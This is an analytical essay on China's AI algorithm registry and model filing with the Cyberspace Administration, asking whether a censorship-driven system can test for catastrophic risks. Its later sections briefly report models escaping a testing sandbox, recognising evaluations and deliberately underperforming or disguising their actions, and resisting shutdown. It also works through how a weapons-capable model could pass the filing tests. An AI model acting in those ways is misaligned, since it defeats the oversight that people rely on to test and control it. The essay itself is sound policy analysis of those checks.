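# The sceptical view of China's algorithm registry as a tool of political control

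## How China's algorithm registry and model filing work

China requires the providers of many public AI services to file those services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that also runs online censorship. Some China analysts and rights groups stress the political side of this system. Does it follow that such a regime is unfit to check AI for catastrophic dangers, such as help with mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control, or to put limits on AI development?

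The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was first responsible for cybersecurity and information control, under a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and has since become a powerful data regulator as well. It leads on AI filings but shares AI policy with other agencies. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes three other central agencies, all keen to promote the industry, as a counterweight to the CAC.

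### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The filing duty began with recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video, post or product a user sees. Four agencies, led by the CAC, issued rules for them at the end of 2021, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, shows that the original procedure was modest. Under Article 24, a provider has ten working days after starting its service to report its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Under Article 25, the authorities then have 30 working days to issue a filing number, and that article lets them refuse only if the paperwork is incomplete. A provider that fails to file and refuses to correct this risks having its updates suspended and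 a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

Article 27 adds a security assessment (the Chinese word for "security" also means "safety"). Article 28 goes beyond the filing form by letting the authorities carry out their own assessments and set deadlines for corrections, and by requiring providers to help them with technology and data.

Filing and assessment are compulsory only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This is the 2023 wording of the legal test, as given in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study of the registry by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The CAC had already used the test in 2018, before the AI rules, in provisions on security assessments for internet services. The law firm Morrison Foerster reads all of China's AI-specific regulations as referring providers to those provisions.

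The next rules, which took effect in January 2023, covered "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, voices, images and video. They repeated the two duties almost unchanged. Their one addition, which the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (解, 任 and 周, 2026) also point out in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, was to require companies that supply the technology to file, as well as those that run the service. Baidu therefore has two entries for its ERNIE model, one as the provider of a consumer app and website and one as technical supporter for business clients.

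After ChatGPT's release, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other central regulators on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). Article 17 of the measures adds little on filing. It requires providers of generative services that meet the opinion trigger to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules, so on paper a chatbot goes through the same procedure as a video feed.

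### A chatbot's way through the two procedures

Several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing process described to Bit Wise a "dual registration system" that combined the old algorithm filing with a separate model filing for generative AI. No published regulation had spelled out the model filing. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

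A company that has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public normally begins with the ordinary algorithm filing, which it submits through an online form. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* goes through the form's user manual field by field, as it stood in 2022. The company enters its registration details and monthly active users, then describes the product and each of its functions in fewer than 500 characters. It describes the algorithm in up to 200 characters, selects its uses from a menu, and answers whether the inputs include biometric or identity data. It also uploads its security self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. The lawyers regarded this stage as easy and largely a formality, and many products don't have to go through any further stage.

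For a public chatbot, model filing follows. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether the company applies or waits for the CAC to ask. Either way it has to hand over a thicker file:

- a security self-assessment report
- the service agreement for users
- the rules its staff follow when they label training data
- a list of keywords that the service blocks
- the set of questions with which the company has tested the model

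The company also opens test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC so that officials can question the chatbot before its public release. Some of the lawyers had heard that the CAC outsources this testing to third-party agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. No official document describes what the testers ask, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the top priority. If the answers do not satisfy the testers, the company fine-tunes the model by training it further on selected examples, then submits it again. This can take several rounds.

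Accounts differ on who makes the final decision. Some of Bit Wise's sources believed that provincial offices run their own tests, while others believed that they only pass documents to Beijing, and practice may vary by province. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* describes local offices forwarding submissions to the central CAC, which must approve them before they are listed publicly. Once a service is approved, the provincial office announces it and the central CAC adds it to a national list, separate from the algorithm registry's website. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in its product. Companies remain in contact with the regulator after launch, much as social media platforms do.

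A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model goes through a lighter process, which local offices handle and which the CAC (国家网信办) calls registration in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). According to *企业AI备案了吗？* by Zhu and Lü (朱 and 吕, 2026), two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents does not normally require a new model filing. Retraining the model substantially may require one, but the published rules set no threshold for how much retraining counts.

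### What officials see

The public entries for the first 30 algorithm filings, which the CAC released in August 2022, did not support news reports suggesting that Chinese internet companies had given up their most valuable secrets. Weibo, a social media platform, said it ranked trending searches by adding up search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient", a formula an outsider could more or less have guessed.

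Officials receive more information than the public does. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) used screenshots from the same user manual to find that officials ask companies for the name and source of every dataset used in training, along with the self-assessment, which stays confidential. They found no sign that the authorities get direct access to the algorithms or the underlying code. Companies may not have to provide the dataset information, since Pekingnology read those fields as optional. Officials also do not necessarily understand what they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

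The description above covers the registry before chatbots. The test accounts in model filing let officials see how a model behaves before its release, which a form cannot show. But officials see the model roughly as a user would. Bit Wise's description of the procedure does not mention access to the training process or to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

### Registration or licence?

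Whether the system is a register or a licence matters for both how we read it politically and how useful it could be for safety. As Bit Wise points out, a plain register would be a light-touch measure. A licence would let the government decide which models go online, making it a stronger tool of social control and, potentially, a stronger tool against the risks of future frontier models.

Bit Wise quotes two leading scholars who differ on whether the filing process amounts to licensing. Zhang cites lawyers who say that many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that regulators came to treat the process as "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety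 and security.

Zhang and Sheehan's disagreement is less clear-cut than the two quotations suggest. Zhang's *The Promise and Perils* also calls the assessment before launch a "licensing requirement", and says no other country has one for such services. But the paper argues that regulators have been lenient. Between the draft and the final Interim Measures, the drafters exempted services that are not open to the public, replaced a strict duty of accuracy with something closer to due diligence, and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that had produced illegal content. Zhang seems to think that the rules formally require a licence but officials apply them leniently, whereas Sheehan thinks officials turned what was formally a registration into a licence.

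The lawyers' comments to Bit Wise support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. Ordinary algorithm filing is registration, but model filing works as a licence, because officials test the product first and can keep it offline. One lawyer said a company cannot really "fail", since it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may repeat this process for a long time. The number that do is unknown, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had filed successfully. This is not a pass rate, because 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted a public launch.

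Those interviews took place between April and June 2024, more than two years ago, and the lawyers warned that the procedure kept changing. One said the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline model filing and cut its cost to companies.

Later accounts suggest that the basic structure is still in place. Chambers' legal practice guide *Cybersecurity 2026* still describes a "dual filing" for generative products, and Zhu and Lü, writing in August 2026, treat filing as a step to complete before a product goes into regular operation. It is less clear whether the rounds of testing still run as they did in 2024.

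Enforcement has become more visible. MLex reports in *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026) that the internet regulator in the city of Wuxi summoned a company in March 2026 that had neither registered its AI application nor carried out the required safety evaluation. In April the CAC opened a national campaign against abuses in AI applications, with missing filings among its first targets. Zhu and Lü report that officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in the first phase, for violations of all kinds, not just failure to file. Chambers warns that the CAC may take down a service that skips the procedure, particularly if it has many users or produces illegal content.

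### How many services have filed

By August 2024, 190 models had completed filing. The total reached 748 services by the end of 2025, including 446 filed that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest CAC figures, to 31 October 2026, show 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications built on filed models. More services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

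The older algorithm registry is much larger. It listed 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, which draws on data from the consultancy Trivium. The two lists count slightly different things, and a company may file one model twice, as Baidu did. Still, the gap fits the lawyers' statement that most products stop at the easy stage.

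Model filing has also sped up within the past year. Digital Policy Alert counted 48 services that completed it in January and February 2026 and 133 in September and October (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026). The increase could reflect more testers or less thorough tests, and the totals alone don't show which.

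## What the analysts and rights groups have said

A person who calls the filing system a tool of political control may be making either of two claims, and the sceptical view depends on both. The first is that the CAC collects filings and tests chatbots chiefly so that the Communist Party can shape what people read online. The second is that a system with this purpose is therefore a poor way to check AI for catastrophic dangers or to limit its development.

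The descriptive claim could be true even if the suitability claim is false. A customs service that exists to collect duty will also find smuggled weapons, because both tasks involve opening containers. A ministry with no interest in censorship might still employ nobody who can test a model. Proof that Chinese chatbots dodge questions about Tiananmen Square therefore supports only the descriptive claim. To show that the officials are unfit, a critic would also have to show, for instance, that they lack the skills or that political work leaves them no time for anything else.

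The legal scholar Jeremy Daum discusses these rules in a podcast, contributors to Stanford's DigiChina discuss them in its forums, and the rights group Freedom House covers them in its annual reports. None of them makes the suitability claim there, and several accept only part of the descriptive claim, though all are obvious sources to cite for the sceptical view.

### How much of the system is censorship

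Daum works at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and translates Chinese legislation for the website China Law Translate. In April 2023, soon after the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI, he discussed them on the Sinica podcast. The host, Kaiser Kuo, asked how far a desire to censor had motivated the draft. In The China Project's transcript, *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, Daum answers that censorship is "part of it", but that it is better to see China as trying to apply its whole data regime and existing laws to a new technology.

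Daum's overview of the draft sorted its concerns under five headings: censorship and content controls, discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation, and privacy and data protection. Censorship takes a unique form in China, he said, but other countries are also trying to deal with the other four. Bill Clinton once compared regulating the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. Daum thinks Clinton was right, although people usually quote the line to show how wrong he was about China. Daum sees another nail in each new set of Chinese rules, on livestreams, comment sections, algorithms and now chatbots.

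This is a weaker claim than "the registry serves political control", but Daum wasn't defending the system. He pointed out that the draft made companies liable as producers of whatever their tools generate. He also explained how Chinese speech rules can be both patchy and effective. He said they mostly target disturbances, such as harm to social stability or embarrassment to the nation, rather than content as such. Officials can leave much online and act when something causes trouble. Knowing this, people hold back, even those who only meant to share something harmless.

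Daum compared the rules on real names and traceable AI content to surveillance cameras in a public place, because nobody is necessarily watching but there is a record to check if a problem comes up. He said the purpose was social stability. But a record of which tool produced a video would help an investigator trace a scam as easily as a call to protest.

The podcast's other guest, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium, disagreed more strongly with the censorship reading. She said Chinese internet policy nearly always mixes "a little bit of sweet and a little bit of sour". The sour is the duty to uphold socialist values and the state's growing control over information, and the sweet is consumer protection, which on paper often goes further than in Western democracies. Schaefer agreed that the censorship is real, but thought foreign observers were wrong to conclude from it that the rest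 must be insincere. The Chinese state has largely exempted itself from its privacy rules, she argued, so it has every reason to enforce them against companies.

Schaefer's best example was the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which created the registry. The policy debate at the time was about disinformation and "information cocoons", but also about delivery drivers. If one driver makes a trip in 15 minutes by running red lights, the algorithm sets 15 minutes as the target for the next driver.

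DigiChina had collected similar readings in August 2021, when the CAC published those rules in draft. It invites specialists to comment separately on a new Chinese rule, so it has no single position. In *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called much of the draft "common sense stuff", such as keeping user data secure and monitoring one's own systems. She treated the duties to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" as products of China's controlled information environment. Her doubts were mostly practical. She could not see how a ban on addictive algorithms would apply to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, whose algorithm is designed to keep people watching.

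Rogier Creemers of Leiden University wrote that political content was "not the only issue at stake". He pointed to the articles on price discrimination and on the algorithms that dispatch delivery drivers, and saw the Party's paternalism about online morality in the draft as a whole. He also noted that the draft covered companies' algorithms but not the government's own, like other recent laws that strengthen people's rights as consumers and employees but give them few rights they can enforce against the state. Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, attributed the draft largely to a backlash against big platforms like Alibaba and Tencent, whose practices included charging more to customers who had bought a product before or who owned an expensive phone.

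These comments are about the whole draft, however, and filing is only one part of it. The filing duty depends on a political test, while the articles on drivers and shoppers do not. On paper, an algorithm that treats drivers badly need not appear in the registry unless the service also meets the opinion trigger. The registry is therefore more political than the rules around it, at least in whom it covers. It collects a broader range of information, since the form includes questions about biometric data that have little to do with public opinion.

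Creemers put more weight on content control in April 2023, when the subject was chatbots. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, he called the new draft unsurprising because the CAC had issued very similar rules for every kind of online content since gaining primary authority over it in 2014. The draft's lists of banned material, liability for large providers and security requirements all resembled those in earlier rules. Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations agreed that the draft did not depart from existing censorship policy.

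Other contributors to the same forum stressed different things. The lawyers Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan said the draft covered several issues that governments everywhere were debating, such as bias and the quality of training data, and others that particularly concerned Beijing, such as content moderation. Caroline Meinhardt, a student editor, read the draft as a sign of a coming crackdown on mass data collection. Matt Sheehan was more interested in the filing system as a tool that regulators could reuse in successive regulations.

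The descriptive claim had support in 2023, but mostly in the qualified form that content control was central to the CAC's work and the rules also did other things. This commentary predates the final Interim Measures, and nobody in these discussions described model filing. Bit Wise's sources expected the testers for model filing to put content first, so the descriptive claim is probably stronger for chatbots today than Daum's remarks suggest. A later interview, The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on how Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025), has a blunter title, but it refers to control of the industry, not fitness to oversee dangerous AI.

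### What the rights groups found

*Freedom on the Net*, a yearly survey of online freedom by the American organisation Freedom House, treats China's AI rules as one more part of the censorship system. Its 2024 China chapter, the last full-length one before budget cuts, reports that the CAC requires text from language models to embody "core socialist values". The rules also class providers of generative AI as producers of online content, which brings them under the CAC's existing censorship regulations. A standard from February 2024 bars developers from training on any dataset with more than 5 percent "illegal and harmful information". The chapter also mentions a more favourable part of the recommendation rules, which makes companies meet transparency requirements and let users choose whether to receive automated recommendations.

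The chapter is most useful for its account of the enforcement behind the filing duty. In February 2023, before any draft rules on generative AI existed, regulators told Chinese technology firms to cut off access to ChatGPT and disclose their own plans for chatbots. The founder of ChatYuan, an early Chinese chatbot, said it would filter certain keywords and have more layers of review than people abroad might expect. The CAC reported that in 2023 it shut down 14,624 "illegal" websites, removed 259 apps and had platforms close 127,878 accounts. In January 2024 it announced penalties for censoring too little against several companies, including Baidu, which files its ERNIE model with the same agency.

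Freedom House gave China 9 points out of 100 in 2024 and again in the abridged chapter for 2025. China received 7 points out of 25 for access to the internet, 2 out of 35 for limits on content and none out of 40 for users' rights. Freedom House bases the scores on 21 questions, such as whether the state blocks websites, whether ordinary users censor themselves and whether people go to prison for what they post. None of the questions is about what an AI model can do or how well a regulator tests one. A score of 9 is strong evidence of political control over the internet, but the score is not meant to measure oversight of catastrophic risk, and a country with no such oversight could score 90.

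One of the 21 questions comes near the subject. It concerns whether the bodies that regulate service providers and digital technology are free, fair and independent, and China received 0 points out of 4. Independence matters for safety too, since a regulator that answers to political leaders may find it hard to stop a model those leaders want. But the same dependence could help a regulator overrule a powerful company when the leadership is worried, although Freedom House draws neither conclusion.

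It also reports that the authorities keep their censorship directives secret and that nobody can challenge the directives in court. If the CAC's model tests were equally secret and closed to challenge, outsiders would have trouble judging their quality, whatever their purpose.

The latest survey adds little on China's AI rules. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026), the main essay of *Freedom on the Net 2026*, again puts China among the world's worst environments for internet freedom. One sentence mentions concerns that AI models can reinforce censorship in countries like Russia and China. The rest of the passage on AI regulation covers child protection, harassment, labelling and impersonation, with examples from Australia, Britain, India and Mexico. As expected for a survey of internet freedom, it does not mention catastrophic risk, so the omission is hardly evidence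 for or against the CAC.

The chatbots' behaviour is more direct evidence than the text of the rules. Voice of America (VOA), the American broadcaster, reported that chatbots such as Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen either repeat state propaganda or give no answer on subjects like Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen Square. Funk, a researcher at Freedom House, told VOA that China was "pioneering" the practice of embedding censorship by controlling the data from which chatbots learn. Freedom House's 2024 chapter cites similar press reports, including a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article on chatbots that would not talk about Xi Jinping's leadership.

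Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes the same development more generally, with censorship now extending beyond media and online platforms and political requirements increasingly going into the design and operation of AI systems. This is a strong form of the descriptive claim. If it is right, political control acts on a model while developers are building it, well before officials test it.

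A chatbot may refuse a request because of company policy rather than state censorship. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) examines both national laws and company practices, and covers Brazil, China, the European Union, India, South Korea and the United States. The group had earlier found that vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech and access to information, but by April 2025 it saw signs that some models were becoming more open. To show that Beijing is behind a refusal, a tester would want to put the same question to comparable models from other countries. The cause is hardly in doubt when a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen, but whether the same chatbot would help someone make a weapon has to be tested separately.

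### Who comes closest to calling the system unfit

Daum called the draft AI rules "really a band aid", something the authorities put out quickly to plug a leak. He was contrasting the draft with China's long-term plans, such as pooled computing power and a national data market, and complaining that foreign governments and media treat every new document as equally important. He was not making the suitability claim, even if "band aid" suggests a poor defence against catastrophe. His argument implies that nobody should judge what China can do about AI safety from its filing rules alone.

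In DigiChina's 2023 forum, Triolo, by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that ChatGPT had alarmed Chinese censors, who were used to blocking websites and searching for forbidden words. Keyword blocking would not work on a chatbot, because it composes a new answer to each question. The CAC would have to make companies build "political alignment" into their models through the choice of training data and feedback from human raters. Triolo wrote that it was unclear how the CAC would monitor and evaluate the algorithms, and whether its traditional content authorities were "up to the task".

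The task Triolo had in mind was mainly political. He doubted that censors could control chatbots, which is nearly the opposite of saying that they are too good at censorship to be useful for anything else. One could extend his doubt and argue that an office that struggles to judge an answer about Taiwan will struggle more with one about pathogens, which requires specialists it may not have. That is a fair argument about skill, but Triolo did not make it, and it does not depend on the CAC's political purpose, since it would apply equally to an inexperienced health ministry.

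His doubt is also dated, because model filing has since given officials a way to examine chatbots before launch. The behaviour VOA describes suggests that developers have learned to align their models politically, at least on the best-known subjects.

Critics in 2023 mostly feared that the rules would limit AI development too much. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Regulations* starts from the strong claim that the Party puts control of information ahead of innovation, and warns that this might dramatically hinder Chinese language models and leave the country a step behind the West. Schaefer expected trouble from the draft's requirement that training data be accurate and objective, because no company could then train a model on the open internet. Daum thought the standard unworkable. He gave the example of an old picture of a unicorn, which is false because unicorns don't exist, but may be an accurate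 copy of a famous work.

If the draft had survived, its censorship rule about truth would have severely limited AI development. Schaefer had predicted that companies would complain to the CAC, and the final measures did soften the rule. This counts against a simple version of the suitability claim, because the CAC was willing to propose rules that would have constrained training itself. In the end, the government was not willing to let them slow the industry. Toner had asked in the same forum whether the draft was meant to apply to research at all.

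Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) come closest to stating the sceptical view outright. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, they write that China has so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". They connect this view to the rules on training data, permitted output and registration. They also cite an AI safety benchmark by a think tank under China's industry ministry, in which the "content safety" category includes "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty and major national policies.

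Even the phrase "first and foremost" states a priority and leaves room for other concerns. Wong and Fedasiuk are mainly concerned with American competitiveness. They fear that Chinese standards will spread abroad and favour Chinese companies, and they want Washington to take part in writing the global rules. They acknowledge that some of China's AI governance deals with matters also under review in the United States, such as copyright and the protection of children. Political content is also just one of a range of categories in the benchmark they cite. The weight a regulator gives to other concerns matters most with a model that gives faultless answers on Taiwan but would also help a user grow a dangerous pathogen, because a regulator who looks only for political trouble would approve it.

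## Whether a content regulator can test for catastrophic risk

Triolo doubted in 2023 that the CAC could control chatbots even politically. The step from political purpose to unfitness for safety work needs a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The tests before launch look mainly for forbidden content.
2. A censorship body runs them.
3. Finding dangerous capabilities takes different tests and different skills.
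4. The system is therefore unfit to oversee catastrophic risk.

### The 31 risks

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires companies and users to "uphold the core socialist values", twelve official values including prosperity and patriotism. The same clause bans output that incites people to subvert the state, damages the country's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. Four further clauses cover discrimination, business ethics and intellectual property, other people's rights, and the accuracy and reliability of model output.

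TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned these clauses into requirements a company can test. Under its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a company that files has to assess its service, or hire a third party to do so, and submit the report. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the successor issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main numbers. Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups that follow Article 4 clause by clause.

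| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Rights of others | 7 | physical or mental health, privacy, reputation | 20 |
| Special types of service | 2 | inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

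The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the topics of the other 870. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and software checks its answers to at least 1,000 drawn the same way. The model passes if at least 90% of its answers contain none of the 31 risks.

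A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model can't pass by refusing every question about China.

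The tests look mainly for forbidden content, but much of that content isn't political. Only eight of the 31 risks come under core socialist values, and some of those, such as terrorism, would concern regulators in any country. A question bank of the minimum size, 2,000 questions, needs only 400 on those eight, which leaves room for risks such as age discrimination and leaked trade secrets. The tests are of limited use for overseeing catastrophic risk because nearly all of them concern the content of a model's answers, and the list includes few catastrophic dangers.

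### Weapons, malware and self-replication

In the general provisions of its 2024 standard, TC260 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the risk that someone could use a model to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But those provisions are in Chapter 4, and the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company can submit a complete report without testing for any of these dangers.

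The national standard leaves the passage out. It adds a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted to change a model's behaviour. These inspections are useful for security but don't measure what a model can do. The drafters also moved the list of risks, which was normative in the 2024 version, into an appendix "for reference". The standard is recommended, not compulsory, although it supports the filing procedure. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, thinks it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

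A tester could fit a weapons question under an existing heading. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or harming someone's health. But neither document requires the company to write such a question.

Operators' practice seems to match the paperwork. On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported on that year's police inspections of filed and registered AI services. The police found that most operators still put their protective resources into making models "say fewer wrong things", and lacked verifiable control over outputs and the flow of data. The bureau called filing an admission procedure, "not proof of safety". This criticism comes from inside the Chinese state, though the bureau was concerned more with crime and data security than with catastrophe.

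Asia Society judges in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), its account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, that Chinese authorities still focus on information security and content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It adds that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. If so, the gaps in the standard matter more, because a lab that tests only for the risks the rules cover won't look for others.

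Some labs may run such tests privately. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published at or before launch.

### A dangerous model that would pass

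Take again the chatbot that is faultless on politics but would help a user make a biological weapon. (If it refused every political question, it would fail. In a bank of 500 questions that a model should answer, China's political system and heroic martyrs alone account for at least 40, or 8%.)

Suppose the company is unusually conscientious and devotes all 50 of its terrorism questions, in a bank of 2,000, to weapons. The model fails all 50 and gets everything else right. A random draw of 1,000 questions will contain about 25 of the 50, so the model will score about 97.5%, well above the 90% pass mark. The refusal test is stricter, but the model would usually pass that too. If 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse are about weapons, and it answers all 20, a draw of 300 will contain about 12 of them. The model will then refuse about 96% of the questions drawn, just above the 95% pass mark.

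An average score is a reasonable measure for insults or copyright violations, where an occasional mistake does limited harm, but one useful answer about a pathogen may be enough to help someone cause a catastrophe. The regulator could keep its method and add weapons as a 32nd risk with a separate and much higher pass mark.

Officials might still catch dangerous instructions when they test the chatbot themselves. They can ask anything through the test accounts, and one alarming answer could persuade them to withhold approval. They probably wouldn't need a new law, since Article 4 already bans content that endangers national security. But one of them would have to think to ask for such instructions, and be able to tell whether the instructions would work.

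The filing would be even less likely to catch a model that refuses weapons questions but can break into computer networks when a user gives it tools. To detect this, a tester has to connect the model to a practice network and see how far it gets. Neither standard includes such an exercise. The danger is not remote for Chinese models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, at the British AI Security Institute.

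A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that recognised an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or disguised what they had done, to get a better result. It acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. The committee behind the question bank therefore knows of at least one danger that a question bank could miss.

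### The censor and its experts

The CAC (国家网信办) belongs to the Party as well as the state. Its notice on the latest filings ends with the names of both the state regulator and the office of Xi's cyberspace commission. Zhuang Rongwen, who promised to streamline filing in 2024 as head of the CAC, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Such an office is likely to look for political trouble first.

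These ties explain the CAC's priorities better than they explain its abilities. They could also push the agency towards safety work, since Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

A more serious objection is that the CAC may lack the necessary skills. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires people who can tell a working method from one that merely sounds right, and testing its hacking ability requires security engineers. Little is public about how many such people the CAC employs. The story of ByteDance staff explaining their algorithms to it in metaphors suggests limited technical expertise, but that was before chatbots.

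The agency also draws on outside expertise. 钛媒体's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre among the bodies that worked on Framework 3.0. The national standard's drafters came from the national internet emergency centre, a police research institute, Tsinghua University and companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes TC260 as "technically powerful" and as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding rules. The CAC therefore has considerable expertise to draw on, though some of it comes from companies whose models have to pass the tests.

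Other Chinese testers already look for dangers that the filing standard omits. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that runs independent evaluations of frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, also covered a February update to the safety benchmark of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The academy added a "frontier safety" category, which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

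The CAC would therefore not need to build a laboratory from scratch, especially if it already outsources its tests, as some of Bit Wise's lawyers had heard. But the academy reports to a different ministry, and its results would affect a company's filing only if the CAC asked for them.

### Reusing the filing system

Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) gives a good reason not to assume that a regulator whose purpose is to control content is unfit to test for catastrophic risk. He describes the algorithm registry as "regulatory scaffolding", a reusable tool that makes each new regulation easier to build, while officials gain experience with each set of rules. Sheehan accepts that information control is a central goal of all the rules that use the registry. But he argues that disclosure duties, model audits and technical standards can serve different purposes in different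 countries, from controlling speech to democratic oversight of automated decisions.

The registry's history supports him up to a point. The recommendation rules grew out of a 2017 backlash against ByteDance's news apps, whose feeds the Party saw as a threat to its control of public debate. Officials added protections for delivery drivers and shoppers later, as the policy discussion widened. New kinds of product are still being added to the model filing list, including three services that run on phones and one designed for humanlike interaction in September and October 2026. But these are all services for the public, and testing what an attacker could do with a model would be a bigger change.

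The filing system appeals to a safety regulator mainly because officials can hold back a public chatbot before anyone uses it. Compliance Week predicts that Beijing will extend the system when China has its "Mythos moment". Mythos is an Anthropic model that China's state security minister has named as a possible serious risk to critical infrastructure.

Officials who see only what a user sees could learn little from a test for catastrophic risk. To find the worst a model can do, a tester needs a version without its safeguards and enough time to try it with different tools. Even with that access, the test would come just before release, too late to limit training or internal use, and some systems never undergo it.

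The CAC might not be the agency that runs such tests. Sheehan thought its lead could become "more tenuous" as regulation moved beyond online content, and that the science ministry might gain influence. Whichever agency ran the tests, more than two services now complete filing each day, far too many for specialists to examine each at length. Only the most capable models would need such an examination, so the regulator would first have to decide which those were.

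### Frontier-safety plans and whom they bind

Chinese regulators have known about these dangers since at least September 2024, when TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, the committee added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. A commentary on the CAC's website, quoted by China Daily, lists humanity's long-term survival among the framework's concerns.

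A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary highlights version 2.0's section on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. TC260 recognised that extremists might obtain such knowledge through AI, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. The filing system could easily include this measure, since companies already have to filter their training data for illegal content. Version 3.0, from September 2026, covers models that resist shutdown or attack outside systems on their own initiative. It also calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risks, though innovation remains its top priority.

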